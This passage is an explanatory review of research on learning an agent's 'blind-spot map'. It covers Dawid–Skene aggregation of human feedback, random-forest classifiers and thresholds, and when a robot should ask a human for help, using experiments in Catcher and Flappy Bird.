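The market crossing's blind-spot probability rises because the first pass makes the back lane and the school crossing look safe. Their labels, nearly all "acceptable", then count almost entirely towards c, which falls to 0.133 in the second M-step, while b rises to 0.524. The market crossing's four "unacceptable" labels out of ten are now hard to explain as noise at a safe crossing. By the end, b is about 0.49 and c about 0.05, so one "unacceptable" label outweighs three "acceptable" ones, whereas majority vote gives every label equal weight.

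In its usual setting, where many people label the same items, Dawid–Skene also gives more weight to reliable people, because it estimates a separate confusion matrix for each person (Sinha, Rao and Balasubramanian, 2018, *Fast Dawid-Skene*). *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) reports simulations in which learned weights beat a plain majority vote when the judges were independent and of uneven quality. Ramakrishnan and colleagues use a single matrix for all labels, so their version can't benefit from differences between judges. Among lists of equal length, it ranks observations exactly as the raw count of "unacceptable" labels does. Unlike the raw count, it also learns a cut-off from the data, which in this example is three out of ten.

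The result also depends on updating the probabilities gradually. Sinha and colleagues propose a faster variant that starts from the majority vote and rounds every probability to 0 or 1 after each pass. On their benchmark data it was up to about eight times as fast as the original, with similar accuracy. On the four crossings, though, it stops immediately at the majority vote. With only the hospital counted as a blind spot, b is 0.6 and c is 0.167, so the market crossing's probability of being a blind spot is 0.41, which rounds down to safe.

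### Where the estimate can go wrong

Dawid–Skene doesn't use true labels. It sorts the lists into two groups by their share of "unacceptable" labels, and because of the starting averages, it treats the group with the larger share as the blind spots. If the lists fall into more than two natural groups, it may divide them in the wrong place. Ramakrishnan and colleagues saw this in Catcher when the demonstrator always played optimally. At some safe observations the agent and the demonstrator never disagreed, and at others they sometimes chose different but equally acceptable moves. The algorithm separated the observations without any disagreement from all the others, so it labeled safe observations with harmless disagreements as blind spots.

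Very short lists are another problem. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), which deals with repeated judgements by language models, proves that in models with two hidden classes and one shared pair of error rates, different combinations of prior and error rates fit the data equally well when each item has fewer than three labels. A robot with one label per camera image would have this problem until somebody clustered the images.

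The E-step also multiplies the evidence from all labels as if they were independent, so it would count four labels from the same siren as four pieces of evidence.

### When an "unacceptable" label is proof

Corrections and reviewed demonstrations contain no harmless mismatches, so a safe observation should never receive an "unacceptable" label. Ramakrishnan and colleagues build this into the algorithm by fixing the safe row of the confusion matrix at [1, 0], which means 100% "acceptable" and 0% "unacceptable". In the notation above, c = 0. For any list with at least one "unacceptable" label, S then contains a factor of 0, and

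L = B / (B + 0) = 1.

If the four lists came from corrections, the probability for the school crossing would therefore rise from 0.035 to 1. The market and hospital crossings would also get a probability of 1. Only the back lane would remain uncertain, with an estimate that converges to about 0.03.

When a list has no "unacceptable" labels, the probability of a blind spot depends on the list's length. With the final values of this calculation, α = 0.76 and b = 0.36, a crossing with only three labels, all "acceptable", would have a 0.45 probability of being a blind spot, compared with 0.03 for the back lane, which has ten.

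The 0.03 is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that every blind spot produces "unacceptable" labels at the same rate b. If the back lane were a blind spot where a siren sounds on only 1% of visits, the probability of ten clean labels would be 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90. With the same prior, the probability of a blind spot after those labels would be 0.74. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, criticise Dawid–Skene for a similar reason and add effects for individual items, such as difficulty. The equivalent for a blind-spot map would be a separate danger rate for each observation. Without it, the algorithm is most likely to mark rare dangers as safe, and those are also the dangers that engineers are most likely to have left out of the simulator.

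The constraint also makes the algorithm fragile with real supervisors, because a single mistaken stop permanently flags a safe crossing. If a supervisor wrongly stops the robot on 1% of visits to that crossing, the probability of at least one mistaken stop in 100 visits is 63%. Setting c to a small positive number instead of 0 would let later "acceptable" labels outweigh a mistaken stop.

### Training the classifier

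The second step covers only visited observations, so Ramakrishnan and colleagues extend the verdicts to the rest by training a random forest, a collection of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features, such as whether the fruit is on the right-hand side of the screen and within a certain distance of the paddle. The trees differ because each trains on a random sample of the data and considers random subsets of the features. The forest averages their outputs into a score between 0 and 1. Verdicts with higher confidence count for more in training.

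Blind spots are usually rare, so a forest can be highly accurate without finding any. Suppose the second step produces 1,000 verdicts, of which 20 are "blind spot". A forest that calls everything safe is right 98% of the time. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore choose the forest's settings by the F1-score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of blind spots that are flagged). A forest that flags nothing has a recall of 0 and therefore an F1-score of 0. They try settings at random and test each by three-fold cross-validation, in which the forest trains on two thirds of the data and predicts the remaining third, repeating this until each third has been predicted once.

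They also oversample the blind spots, repeating them in the training data until both classes are the same size. In the final round of training they first set aside 30% of the data, which in this example leaves 700 verdicts, 14 of them "blind spot" and 686 "safe". Repeating each blind spot 49 times gives 686 of each. This makes the trees fit patterns that the blind spots share, but it adds no new examples to the original 14 crossings. If the copying happens before the cross-validation split, the same blind spot can land in both the training part and the test part, and the results then overstate the forest's performance. The papers do not specify the order.

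### Setting the threshold

Oversampling inflates the forest's scores. In the example, it multiplies the odds of a blind spot by 49. If a type of crossing is a blind spot in 2% of cases, the odds are 1 to 49. In the balanced data they become even, and a well-trained forest gives that type a score of 0.5. A cut-off at 0.5 would therefore flag far too many crossings.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues correct for this with the 30% of data they held back. They try different thresholds t and choose the one at which the share of held-back observations scoring above t equals the prior α from the Dawid–Skene step. If α is 2% and there are 300 held-back observations, t lies just below the sixth-highest score. The finished blind-spot map consists of the forest and this threshold.

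This step, which the papers call calibration, only moves the cut-off and leaves the scores inflated. In the example, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 in the balanced data but 9 to 49 in reality, a probability of about 0.16. The papers say that calibrated estimates let the agent weigh the likelihood of an error against the burden of asking, but an agent that used these scores directly would greatly overestimate the risk. Dividing the odds by 49 would correct the scores, assuming that the forest was accurate on the balanced data.

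Any error in α also shifts the threshold. If the true share of blind spots is 2% but Dawid–Skene estimates 0.5%, the map flags one or two of the 300 held-back observations and misses at least four blind spots, however well the forest ranks them. Something like this happened in Catcher when the demonstrator chose acceptable but not optimal moves. The forest separated blind spots from safe observations very well, but the estimated prior was too low, so the agent asked for help too rarely.

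### Why the features have to carry a clue

A random forest can predict blind spots in new places only if, as Ramakrishnan and colleagues assume, blind spots correlate with features available to the agent. Suppose that 10 of 100 crossings are blind spots and that the robot's map shows which 10 crossings are near a hospital. If 8 of the blind spots are among those 10, the forest can learn that a crossing near a hospital has a 0.8 probability of being a blind spot, and any other crossing about 0.02. In a new district with the same pattern, flagging the crossings near hospitals would catch 80% of the blind spots, and 80% of the flagged crossings would be blind spots.

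Suppose instead that the blind spots are spread evenly, with 1 near a hospital and 9 elsewhere. Knowing about the hospital no longer helps, because the probability of a blind spot is 0.1 in both groups. If the robot records many other irrelevant features, the forest will find accidental patterns in them, such as a green door near three of the blind spots, and its scores will vary from crossing to crossing. The threshold will still flag about a tenth of the crossings to match the prior. In a new district, these flags would catch only 1 blind spot in 10, and 9 flags in 10 would be wrong. The map would look as selective as a good one, but if the verdicts used in cross-validation are correct, it should reveal the problem through a low F1-score, about 0.1 instead of 0.8.

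Even a real correlation may not hold elsewhere. A map that learned to flag large white vehicles because they might be ambulances won't help in a country where ambulances are yellow.

### When to ask for help

Once the map is ready, the agent has to decide what to do with it. Suppose that an error costs C, that asking a human costs k, and that the human always gives the right answer. Let q be the probability that the agent's action is an error on this visit, and V the average value of acting correctly. Acting alone is worth V − qC, and asking is worth V − k. Asking is therefore better when

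V − k > V − qC, or qC > k.

The agent should ask when the probability of an error, q, times the penalty for that error, C, exceeds the penalty for asking, k. In the earlier crossing example, C = 100 and k = 0.05, so the agent should ask when q is above 0.0005.

The blind-spot map does not provide q. By definition, it estimates the probability that an observation hides at least one real situation in which the agent's action is unacceptable. Call this probability H. An observation can certainly hide such a situation and still be harmless on almost every visit. If r is the share of visits to a blind spot on which the danger is present, then

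q = H × r,

because a safe observation has no dangerous visits. Two more crossings show how much this matters.

| Crossing | H, from the map | r | q | Expected loss from going | Better choice at a cost of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old bridge | 1 | 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.01 | Go |
| New fire station | 0.03 | 10% | 0.003 | 0.30 | Ask |

At the old bridge, a supervisor once stopped the robot for a siren, so H is 1, but a siren sounds there on only one visit in 10,000. The crossing beside the new fire station has a short, clean record and is probably safe, but if it is a blind spot, the danger is frequent. A map with a threshold of 0.5 makes the robot ask at the bridge and go at the fire station, and both choices are wrong. An agent that put H into the cost rule instead of q would err only towards asking too often, because r is at most 1 and so H is never smaller than q. At the bridge, it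 would expect a loss of 100 instead of 0.01.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that their classifiers treat a missed blind spot and an unnecessary question as equally bad, and suggest changing the threshold when errors are more serious. A lower threshold would make the robot ask at the fire station, but no threshold would make it ask there without also asking at the bridge, because the bridge has the higher H. Their 2020 article leaves a full analysis of the two errors' consequences to future work.

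For corrections collected in ordinary service, the share of "unacceptable" labels in a list, u/n, is a direct estimate of q, how often the agent's action is wrong there. Dawid–Skene starts from this share and then replaces it with an estimate of H. At the market crossing, it turns 0.4 into 0.996, or into 1 in the constrained version. Engineers could keep both numbers and train a second model to predict u/n for unvisited places, but they would need a lot of data. With ten labels, the smallest share above zero is 0.1, which is 200 times the break-even rate.

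## How well the map worked in two simple games

Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the blind-spot map on two small video games, Catcher and Flappy Bird. They made two versions of each game. The agent trained in the plain version. The other version stood in for the real world and contained a danger that the agent had no feature for.

### The hidden danger in each game

In the plain version of Catcher, the reward at each step is W − |xₚ − x_f|, where W is the width of the screen, xₚ is the position of the paddle and x_f is the position of the fruit, so the agent learns to get underneath every fruit. In the "real" version, the left half of the screen works the same way, but some fruits on the right half are bad. For those, the reward is |xₚ − x_f|, with a penalty of −100 for being directly underneath. The agent observes where a fruit is but not whether it is bad, so it moves toward all of them.

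In Flappy Bird, the agent steers a bird through gaps between upper and lower pipes. It observes the heights of the two pipes, the bird's height and speed, and the distance to the pipe. Passing a pipe earns 10 points, crashing loses 10, and flying above a certain height earns 0.1, so the agent learns to stay high and swoop down at the last moment. In the "real" version, some pipes are copper and flying high near one loses 100 points because of the wind, but the agent can't observe what a pipe is made of.

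In both games, the agent observes something that helps the map predict blind spots. All the bad fruits fall on the right, and the agent observes which side a fruit is on. The dangerous wind comes from copper pipes close to the ground, and the agent observes how high a pipe is. The method assumes that blind spots correlate with something observable, and the designers made sure that they did in these games, so the experiments provide little evidence about how often the assumption holds elsewhere.

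To build the oracle, Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained a second agent in the "real" version, with the hidden feature included, and used its learned action values to give demonstrations and judge the first agent's actions. These values also gave them an exact list of blind spots for scoring the map, which nobody would have on a real street. They set the lenient oracle's cut-off at the 70th percentile of mistakes in Flappy Bird and the 95th in Catcher because these levels gave intuitive results. In Catcher, for example, the oracle objected when the paddle was too close to a bad fruit. The oracle's leniency also changes which observations count as blind spots, so strict and lenient scores come from different tests.

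### Finding the blind spots in Catcher

Ramakrishnan and colleagues first tested whether the Dawid–Skene step helped. They compared it with a majority vote over each observation's labels and with a forest trained on all the unaggregated labels. They ran the experiment 25 times and gave more weight to observations the agent visits often.

When the program picked states at random, Dawid–Skene did much better than both baselines. Majority vote labeled most observations safe because "acceptable" labels were far more common. Dawid–Skene also did well on demonstrations from a strict oracle. On demonstrations from a lenient oracle, it only matched majority vote but still beat the raw labels by a wide margin. The lenient demonstrations had the most harmless mismatches and are probably closest to a person walking a robot down a street.

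They then compared the five types of feedback, using Dawid–Skene throughout. The scores are F1-scores, which combine precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

A perfect map scores 1. "Seen" observations occurred in the oracle's feedback and "unseen" ones did not.

| Feedback type | Strict, seen | Strict, unseen | Lenient, seen | Lenient, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random states with judgement | 0.996 | 0.994 | 0.825 | 0.700 |
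| Random states by mismatch | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.837 | 0.833 |
| Demonstrations with review | 0.476 | 0.453 | 0.084 | 0.152 |
| Demonstrations by mismatch | 0.487 | 0.477 | 0.209 | 0.274 |
| Corrections | 0.478 | 0.461 | 0.636 | 0.520 |

With a strict oracle, random sampling finds nearly every blind spot and raises almost no false alarms, so the forest and the label aggregation work when the data cover the whole game. Demonstrations and corrections use the same oracle and algorithm but score less than half as high, because they leave out parts of the game where the agent goes wrong. Outside a game, however, they are the only ways available to collect labels.

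The three realistic types score about the same with a strict oracle because they produce similar data. A strict oracle stops the agent whenever it departs from the best action, which keeps it close to the path a demonstrator would take. Corrections do better than demonstrations with a lenient oracle, because it lets the agent get nearer to the bad fruit before stepping in.

The lowest scores are poor even compared with flagging every observation as a blind spot. That would give a recall of 1 and a precision equal to b, the share of observations that are blind spots, so the F1 would be 2b / (1 + b). If b were 12%, the F1 would be 0.214, slightly higher than mismatch demonstrations scored on seen observations with a lenient oracle.

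"Unseen" here also refers only to other positions of the paddle and fruit in the same game, with the bad fruit still on the right. For the delivery robot, the equivalent would be predicting blind spots at new crossings in a town where the hospital has the same effect as before.

### Flying with help on request

A good F1-score is only a means to acting safely, so Ramakrishnan and colleagues also had the agent use the map while playing. The agent followed its simulator policy except when the map flagged an observation. It then asked the oracle for the best action and took it. The table compares its Flappy Bird results with those of an agent that always asked the oracle and one that never did.

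| Agent | Reward, strict | Steps on which it asked | Reward, lenient | Steps on which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks | 12.69 | 100% | 12.66 | 100% |
| Map from corrections | −147.21 | 21% | −125.44 | 14% |
| Map from mismatch demonstrations | −197.84 | 20% | −186.46 | 23% |
| Map from reviewed demonstrations | −151.15 | 25% | −373.46 | 5% |
| Never asks | −318.77 | 0% | −316.17 | 0% |

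With a lenient oracle, the map from corrections closed 58% of the gap in score between never asking and always asking, and the agent asked for help on only 14% of the steps. The map from mismatch demonstrations closed 39% of the gap and led to more questions. Always asking still beat the best map by a large margin of 138 points, equivalent to 1.4 penalties for flying high near a copper pipe. It beat never asking by the equivalent of 3.3 such penalties.

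These rewards don't include a deduction for asking, which favours the agent that always asks. Suppose that asking on every step would deduct K points over a whole run, that the deduction is proportional to the number of questions, and that all runs are about equally long. With a lenient oracle, the map from corrections then earns −125.44 − 0.14K and always asking earns 12.66 − K. The map is better than always asking if K is above 161, and better than never asking if K is below about 1,360. The map is therefore worth using if a helper's full attention for one run is worth between about 1.6 and 13.6 penalties. The map from reviewed demonstrations has no such range, because never asking earned a higher reward even before any deduction for questions.

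Two useful comparisons are missing from the table. An agent that asked at random on 14% of the steps would show how much of the gain came from asking in the right places. An agent with a perfect map would show how few questions are needed to avoid the penalties. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) made both kinds of comparison in a benchmark for agents that can hand control to a simulated expert. The benchmark penalized agents for each use of the expert, included a method that asks at random, and estimated the best possible performance by training a policy directly under the test conditions. Across 19 virtual environments and 23 methods, no method was consistently the best, and a substantial gap to the best possible policies remained. The benchmark's task is harder in one respect, because the agent doesn't interact with the expert before the test and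 so has no demonstrations or corrections to learn from.

### Worse than never asking

Reviewed demonstrations led to a lower reward than no help, even though the review makes the labels more accurate. Ramakrishnan and colleagues trace the problem to the start of the flight, where the review does harm, as it did with the bad fruit. A lenient oracle still accepts flying high at that point, so the agent climbs without asking and reaches the copper pipe at a height that no demonstration covered.

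This explains why the map gave so little protection, but not why the agent lost 57 points more than one that never asks for help, which also flies high near copper pipes. Occasional help may let the bird survive pipes it would otherwise have hit and so collect more penalties. The difference may also be due to chance. With a strict oracle, the review can't change any labels, because every mismatch counts as unacceptable, but results for the two types of demonstrations still differ by 47 points. Some of that gap may come from the way Dawid–Skene treats reviewed labels, but it is a reason to be cautious about a difference of 57. The safer conclusion is that the review removed most of the benefit of having a map.

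### How a poor map can keep the agent safe

In Catcher, by contrast, the map from mismatch demonstrations had low F1-scores with a lenient oracle, but the agent that used it earned much more reward than one that never asked questions. It also earned more than an agent with a map from corrections, though that map had much better F1-scores and led to fewer questions.

The F1-score counts each observation separately, but in a game, what the agent does at one observation determines which ones it meets next. Suppose a bad fruit is falling ten positions to the right of the paddle, and only the three positions nearest the fruit are blind spots. A map that flags only the positions six and seven steps away has a precision and recall of 0. But the agent has to pass through those positions to reach the fruit. When it reaches a flagged position, it asks the oracle, which sends it back, so it never reaches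 the three blind spots the map missed.

The agent has to ask more questions to get this protection, because it turns round and heads for the fruit again as soon as it leaves the flagged area. The protection also depends on where the false alarms are. The same number of false alarms on the left half of the screen would lead to just as many questions without protecting the agent.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) scores requests for help in a similar way. It combines the precision and recall of an AI agent's questions into a single F1-score, so that an agent can't do well by asking about everything. Training a model with 32 billion parameters to improve that score also made it complete its tasks more often. In Catcher, however, a developer who chose between maps by F1-score alone would have picked the one that led to worse task performance.

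### Demonstrators who don't always choose the best move

The 2018 experiments assumed a demonstrator who always plays optimally, which people rarely do. For the 2020 article, Ramakrishnan and colleagues added a demonstrator who picks at random among the acceptable actions. They also tried an agent whose training in the simulator had stopped early, leaving it with an imperfect policy. The table shows the results in Catcher, where each case used 50,000 labels from the demonstrator.

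| Demonstrator | Simulator policy | Accuracy of Dawid–Skene | F1, seen | F1, unseen | Reward | Steps on which the agent asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Optimal | 0.477 | 0.134 | 0.258 | 44.9 | 28.8% |
| Varied | Optimal | 0.929 | 0.628 | 0.396 | −9.7 | 15.4% |
| Optimal | Imperfect | 0.388 | 0.333 | 0.332 | 53.9 | 51.2% |
| Varied | Imperfect | 0.944 | 0.481 | 0.295 | 17.7 | 9.0% |

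The varied demonstrator roughly doubled the accuracy of the Dawid–Skene verdicts. An optimal demonstrator's labels had split the safe observations into two groups. Varied play produces mismatches everywhere, so the safe observations all look alike and the blind spots stand out by having many more mismatches. This takes a lot of data, and with few labels the varied demonstrator gave worse verdicts than the optimal one, because the mismatch rates of safe observations and blind spots were still hard to tell apart.

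The improvement is clearest in the ROC curve, which plots the share of blind spots that the map catches against the share of safe observations that it wrongly flags, at every possible threshold. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen blind spot scores higher than a randomly chosen safe observation, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The area was 0.6 with the optimal demonstrator's data and 0.96 with the varied demonstrator's.

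Yet the reward fell from 44.9 to −9.7. The algorithm underestimated the share of blind spots, which pushed the threshold too high, so the agent asked too rarely to benefit from its excellent ranking. Collecting more labels lowered the reward further, because it made the algorithm more confident in an estimate that was too low.

To confirm that the threshold was at fault, Ramakrishnan and colleagues gave both agents the true share of blind spots. The agent that had learned from varied demonstrations then earned far higher rewards than the other. The true share would be unknown in practice, so they also tried a mixture of demonstrations. A third of the agent's labels came from optimal demonstrations, which it used to estimate the share of blind spots, and the rest came from varied demonstrations, which it used to find the blind spots themselves. The agent earned much higher rewards with this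 mixture than with varied demonstrations alone.

The mixture works because one error offsets another. Optimal demonstrations raise the estimate because Dawid–Skene mislabels many safe observations as blind spots. In Catcher that pushed the threshold in a useful direction, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to balance in a different task. It would be more principled to set the threshold by weighing the harm of errors against the burden of questions. Another option is to learn directly when to ask. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) reports that, in offline simulations, a learned policy for requesting help led to a larger explored area and more progress after each request than threshold rules did.

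An imperfect simulator policy had the reverse effect. Because the agent often chose a poor action, it disagreed with the demonstrator more, and Dawid–Skene overestimated the share of blind spots. The agent asked on about half of its steps and earned the highest reward in the table. Part of the gain is unrelated to the map, because an agent that plays badly is less likely to move directly under a bad fruit and so earns a higher reward even if it never asks. Ramakrishnan and colleagues call this an artifact of the game.

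They also write that performance was better with both imperfections than with either alone. Their numbers support this only for the accuracy of Dawid–Skene. With both imperfections, the F1-score on unseen observations was lower than with either alone, and the reward of 17.7 was well below the 53.9 that the imperfect policy earned with an optimal demonstrator. They credit the improvement to an agent that asks much more often, but this agent asked least of the four. Ramakrishnan and colleagues say in the abstract that relaxing the two assumptions helped their models perform better, which is true of some measures and false of others. For a robot whose errors can hurt people, reward matters most, and varied demonstrations lowered it with both policies.

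### Labels for places that the oracle avoids

The other additions of 2020 were meant to cover states that nobody visits. Ramakrishnan and colleagues copied each "unacceptable" label a few steps forward along the agent's predicted path, and corrections then led to higher rewards in both games. In Catcher, they compared this with a deliberately unsafe experiment in which the agent collected its labels while running its simulator policy with nobody stopping it, so it learned about the most dangerous positions by reaching them. The agent with copied labels earned a similar reward without the accidents.

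In Flappy Bird, the agent with the original corrections asked for help on about 15% of its steps. It earned much more reward than an agent that never asked, but well below one that always asked. Copying the labels forward brought its reward closer to the best possible. The improvement relied on a model of which observations follow which, which is easy to learn when a fruit falls straight down at a constant speed. A delivery robot would have to predict where pedestrians and cars will be, and a bad prediction would put the copied labels on the wrong observations.

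For demonstrations, the group began with a fixed set of labels, 250 in Catcher and 1,000 in Flappy Bird, and added more and more corrections. In Catcher, the F1-score on seen observations and the reward both rose considerably. The reward in Flappy Bird also improved. In the Catcher reward test, the group also copied the corrections' "unacceptable" labels forward, so it's unclear how much the corrections alone would have helped.

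*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) reports a similar pattern in simulated robots that learn to avoid side effects, such as breaking a vase on the way to a goal. Corrections prevented side effects with less feedback than other types. Demonstrations by mismatch were less effective alone but became much more useful when combined with corrections. Starting with the demonstrations worked better in a box-pushing task, while starting with the corrections worked better in the vase task. The robots were learning a penalty for bad actions, not a map of blind spots, and the simulated feedback was always immediate and accurate. The results therefore strengthen the case for corrections in virtual worlds, but leave open how corrections compare with other feedback when a person gives them.

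### From the games to a machine

The experiments are good evidence that a simulated agent can learn where to ask for help, and that asking prevents many serious errors. The paper is also unusually open about the weak points, because the near-perfect scores for random sampling show how much the realistic types of feedback miss. It is harder to tell how large the benefit would be on a real machine.

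The amount of data is one reason. At ten labels a second, a delivery robot would log 50,000 labels in 83 minutes, but most of them would describe the same few stretches of pavement. If it needed 50,000 separate visits to crossings, at 50 a day, it would take almost three years. In Catcher, the danger keeps recurring because every game brings new falling fruit, and some of the fruit on the right half of the screen is bad.

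Ramakrishnan and colleagues present the method as a first step and acknowledge most of these limits. They write that it still needs enough feedback from the oracle. An agent could need less if it chose what to ask about, but it would have to request whole runs through the task, because a person can't be dropped into a single state. It would also have to predict which run would teach it the most. They expect real users to provide even less data than the oracle did, with additional kinds of noise. They don't recommend one type of feedback for every task. Corrections were the most informative in the games but require constant supervision, while demonstrations made the agent cautious in some cases and led it into unknown states in others. Ramakrishnan and colleagues left tests with human users, high-dimensional observations, and real robots and cars to future work.

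## Finding the ignored feature and deciding who should act

In the experiments with Catcher and Flappy Bird, the helper knew everything that mattered and the agent had no feature that represented the danger. The 2019 paper drops both assumptions. Its agent can sense a great deal but learned in simulation to ignore most of it, and its human also makes mistakes. Ramakrishnan's doctoral thesis, *Error Discovery through Human-AI Collaboration* (2019), describes this as selective attention by both the agent and the human. The agent has to find out which of its ignored features matter, and then judge at each moment whether it or the human is more likely to make a mistake.

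The method involves three worlds: the simulator, where the agent trains; the "demo world", a part of the real world where the human is comfortable acting and gives demonstrations; and the full real world. In the paper's driving example, the real world has both ambulances and large trucks. The simulator has trucks but no ambulances. The human recognises ambulances but avoids highways with large trucks, so the demonstrations include no large trucks.

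Suppose the delivery robot's virtual town has no sirens but does have unlit cyclists at night, whom the robot detects with a laser. The demonstrator works only by day. On real streets, the robot will meet both sirens and unlit cyclists.

### Which features explain the human's actions

The first step is behaviour cloning, which fits a model to predict the human's action from the features the agent senses. Ramakrishnan and colleagues use logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability for each action. A feature with a weight of zero has no influence on the prediction, so they discard it. The remaining features are an estimate of what the human pays attention to.

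Suppose the robot records four things at the kerb: whether its proximity sensor detects a car close by, whether its camera does, whether a siren is audible, and whether the trees are red. Its simulator policy uses only the proximity sensor. The demonstrations cover 100 moments. A car is close in 30 of them, a siren sounds in 10 others, and the remaining 60 have neither. The demonstrator waits in the 40 moments with a car or a siren and goes in the other 60.

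The trees were green in the virtual town but are red on every real street. They are red whether the demonstrator waits or goes, so their colour doesn't help predict her actions and should get no weight, which makes it a distractor feature. In practice, logistic regression rarely gives a weight of exactly zero without a penalty that pushes small weights to zero, so engineers would need to add one or use a cut-off.

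The camera's car detector gets a weight because the demonstrator waits when a car is close. But the robot already gets this information from its proximity sensor. If the camera feature stayed on the list of missing features, the robot would flag a possible blind spot whenever a car was near.

A second pass removes such duplicates. It starts with the features that the policy already uses plus the newly found ones. It leaves out each new feature in turn, refits the model and measures how well it still predicts the human. If the best of these smaller models is no worse than the original, the pass permanently removes the feature which that model left out, then repeats the procedure. It breaks ties at random.

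| Features in the model | Human actions predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Proximity sensor, camera, siren | 100 of 100 |
| Proximity sensor, siren | 100 of 100 |
| Proximity sensor, camera | 90 of 100 |
| Proximity sensor only | 90 of 100 |

Leaving out the camera doesn't make the model's predictions worse, so the search drops it. Leaving out the siren as well would make the model predict "go" at the 10 moments when the demonstrator stopped to listen, so the search keeps the siren as the robot's only missing feature. In the paper, this search uses all the demonstrations together, before the robot goes to work, whereas Temming describes the robot as scanning its surroundings when the human does something unexpected.

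This test can miss rare dangers. If the demonstrations contain only two sirens, and the demonstrator absent-mindedly crosses during one of them, the siren no longer improves the predictions and the procedure drops it. The test can also drop the more useful of two correlated features. If pedestrians always stop when a siren sounds, the model needs only one of the two features, and which one the procedure keeps is a matter of chance. The robot might be left with "people standing still", which is also true of people at a bus stop. Ramakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that removing features one at a time can go wrong when features matter only in groups, though in their experiments the procedure kept enough features to perform well.

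The test also assumes that people's actions reveal what they care about. *Robots That Know What to Ask* considers cases where they don't. A person guiding a robot arm with a cup of coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and pass a laptop at widely varying distances, even though the laptop matters to her. A model of her actions would give the laptop little weight. When a feature varies widely between demonstrations, the paper's robot treats this as a sign that the person may have neglected it, names the feature and asks for more demonstrations.

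In a study of 12 people with a real robot arm, the learned objective improved when the robot named the feature it was ignoring. It got slightly worse when the robot asked without guidance or first showed its own motion. The improvement also depended on telling the learning algorithm which feature the new demonstrations were about. The experimenters supplied the correct feature each time, so the study tested how people respond to such a question, not whether the robot can identify the ignored feature itself.

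### When a mismatch counts against the agent

Next, the robot compares its planned action in each demonstrated state with the action the fitted model predicts for the human. If the two differ, the mismatch counts as the robot's blind spot when a missing feature is present and as human error otherwise.

| Demonstrated moment | Predicted human action | Robot's action | Missing feature present? | Label for the robot | Label for the human |
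|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road, no siren | Go | Go | No | Safe | Safe |
| Empty road, siren | Wait | Go | Yes | Blind spot | Safe |
| Car approaching, no siren | Go | Wait | No | Safe | Blind spot |

In the last row, the robot has practised with cars for a long time and is ignoring nothing relevant, so the human has probably misjudged the gap. The human gets a blind-spot label even if the mistake was a random slip. To explain why, Ramakrishnan and colleagues describe a human who deviates at random from the best action in 20% of demonstrations, in places where the agent is optimal. Without labels for these slips, the human and the agent would look equally safe there, and the human would needlessly get control half the time.

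A feature counts as present when its value is 1. A danger caused by something missing, such as a traffic light that has gone dark, therefore registers only if engineers have defined a separate feature for it, such as "light out".

The rule fails when the demonstrator reacts to something that no sensor records. Suppose the robot no longer has a microphone, and a siren sounds on 1% of visits to a clear crossing. The demonstrator waits on those visits, but nothing in the sensor data distinguishes them from the rest. The fitted model predicts "go" every time, which matches the robot's plan, so both get a "safe" label and the evidence of the sirens is lost.

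The rule can fail more seriously if ambulances are so common on wide roads that the demonstrator usually waits there. The fitted model then predicts "wait" at wide roads, while the robot plans to go. Because the robot's policy already uses road width, the rule doesn't count it as a missing feature and attributes the mismatch to the human. It therefore favours the robot at the crossings where the robot can't detect the danger. The method of 2018 and 2020 would have treated the same mismatches as evidence against the robot.

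Ramakrishnan and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the agent's features can approximately explain the human's actions. The opposite mistake does less harm. If the demonstrator stops to look at every dog, "dog present" becomes a missing feature, and the robot hands over control near dogs unnecessarily.

A robot could also ask about human actions that it can't explain. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) had a robot ask for help when its features didn't account for a person's correction. The person then guided the robot from states where the missing feature was strong to states where it was absent, and the robot learned the feature from the raw data. They tested this on a physical arm with seven joints and ran a user study in simulation. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) reports that non-experts could teach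 features to a simulated arm this way. In both papers, the robots learned what people want, not where the robots' own policies fail, and the raw data still have to contain the feature.

### Finding human blind spots in simulation

The simulator provides the evidence about the human. The agent has practised there extensively, and Ramakrishnan and colleagues assume that its policy is optimal for every simulated state. They use the fitted model to predict what the human would do in each one, and look up the value of that action in the agent's own estimates:

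ΔQ(s) = Q(s, agent's action) − Q(s, predicted human action).

If ΔQ is above a threshold ε, the state gets a "blind spot" label for the human. The agent gets "safe" labels throughout.

Say the robot is at a dark crossing in the virtual town and its laser detects an unlit cyclist. Waiting is worth 0 and going is worth −50. The model of the human predicts "go", so ΔQ = 50. This exceeds ε = 5, so the situation is a human blind spot. If the predicted human action only wasted a little time, with a ΔQ of 0.2, the label would be "safe".

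The prediction is somewhat doubtful because the demonstrator never showed the robot what she does at night. A feature for unlit cyclists was 0 in every daytime demonstration, so the fitted model has no more basis for giving it weight than the simulator policy had for sirens. The method thus assumes that people don't know about anything missing from their demonstrations. That may be about right for someone who avoids trucks because they make her nervous, but the method would give the same label to a retired truck driver who happened to meet no trucks during the recording.

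### How common each kind of blind spot is

Simulation supplies far more labels than demonstrations do, because simulated data are easier to collect. Suppose there are 100,000 simulated states, of which 20% are human blind spots, and 1,000 demonstrated states, of which 10% are agent blind spots. A classifier trained on the pooled data would get 20,000 examples of human blind spots and 100 of agent blind spots, largely because more states were simulated than demonstrated.

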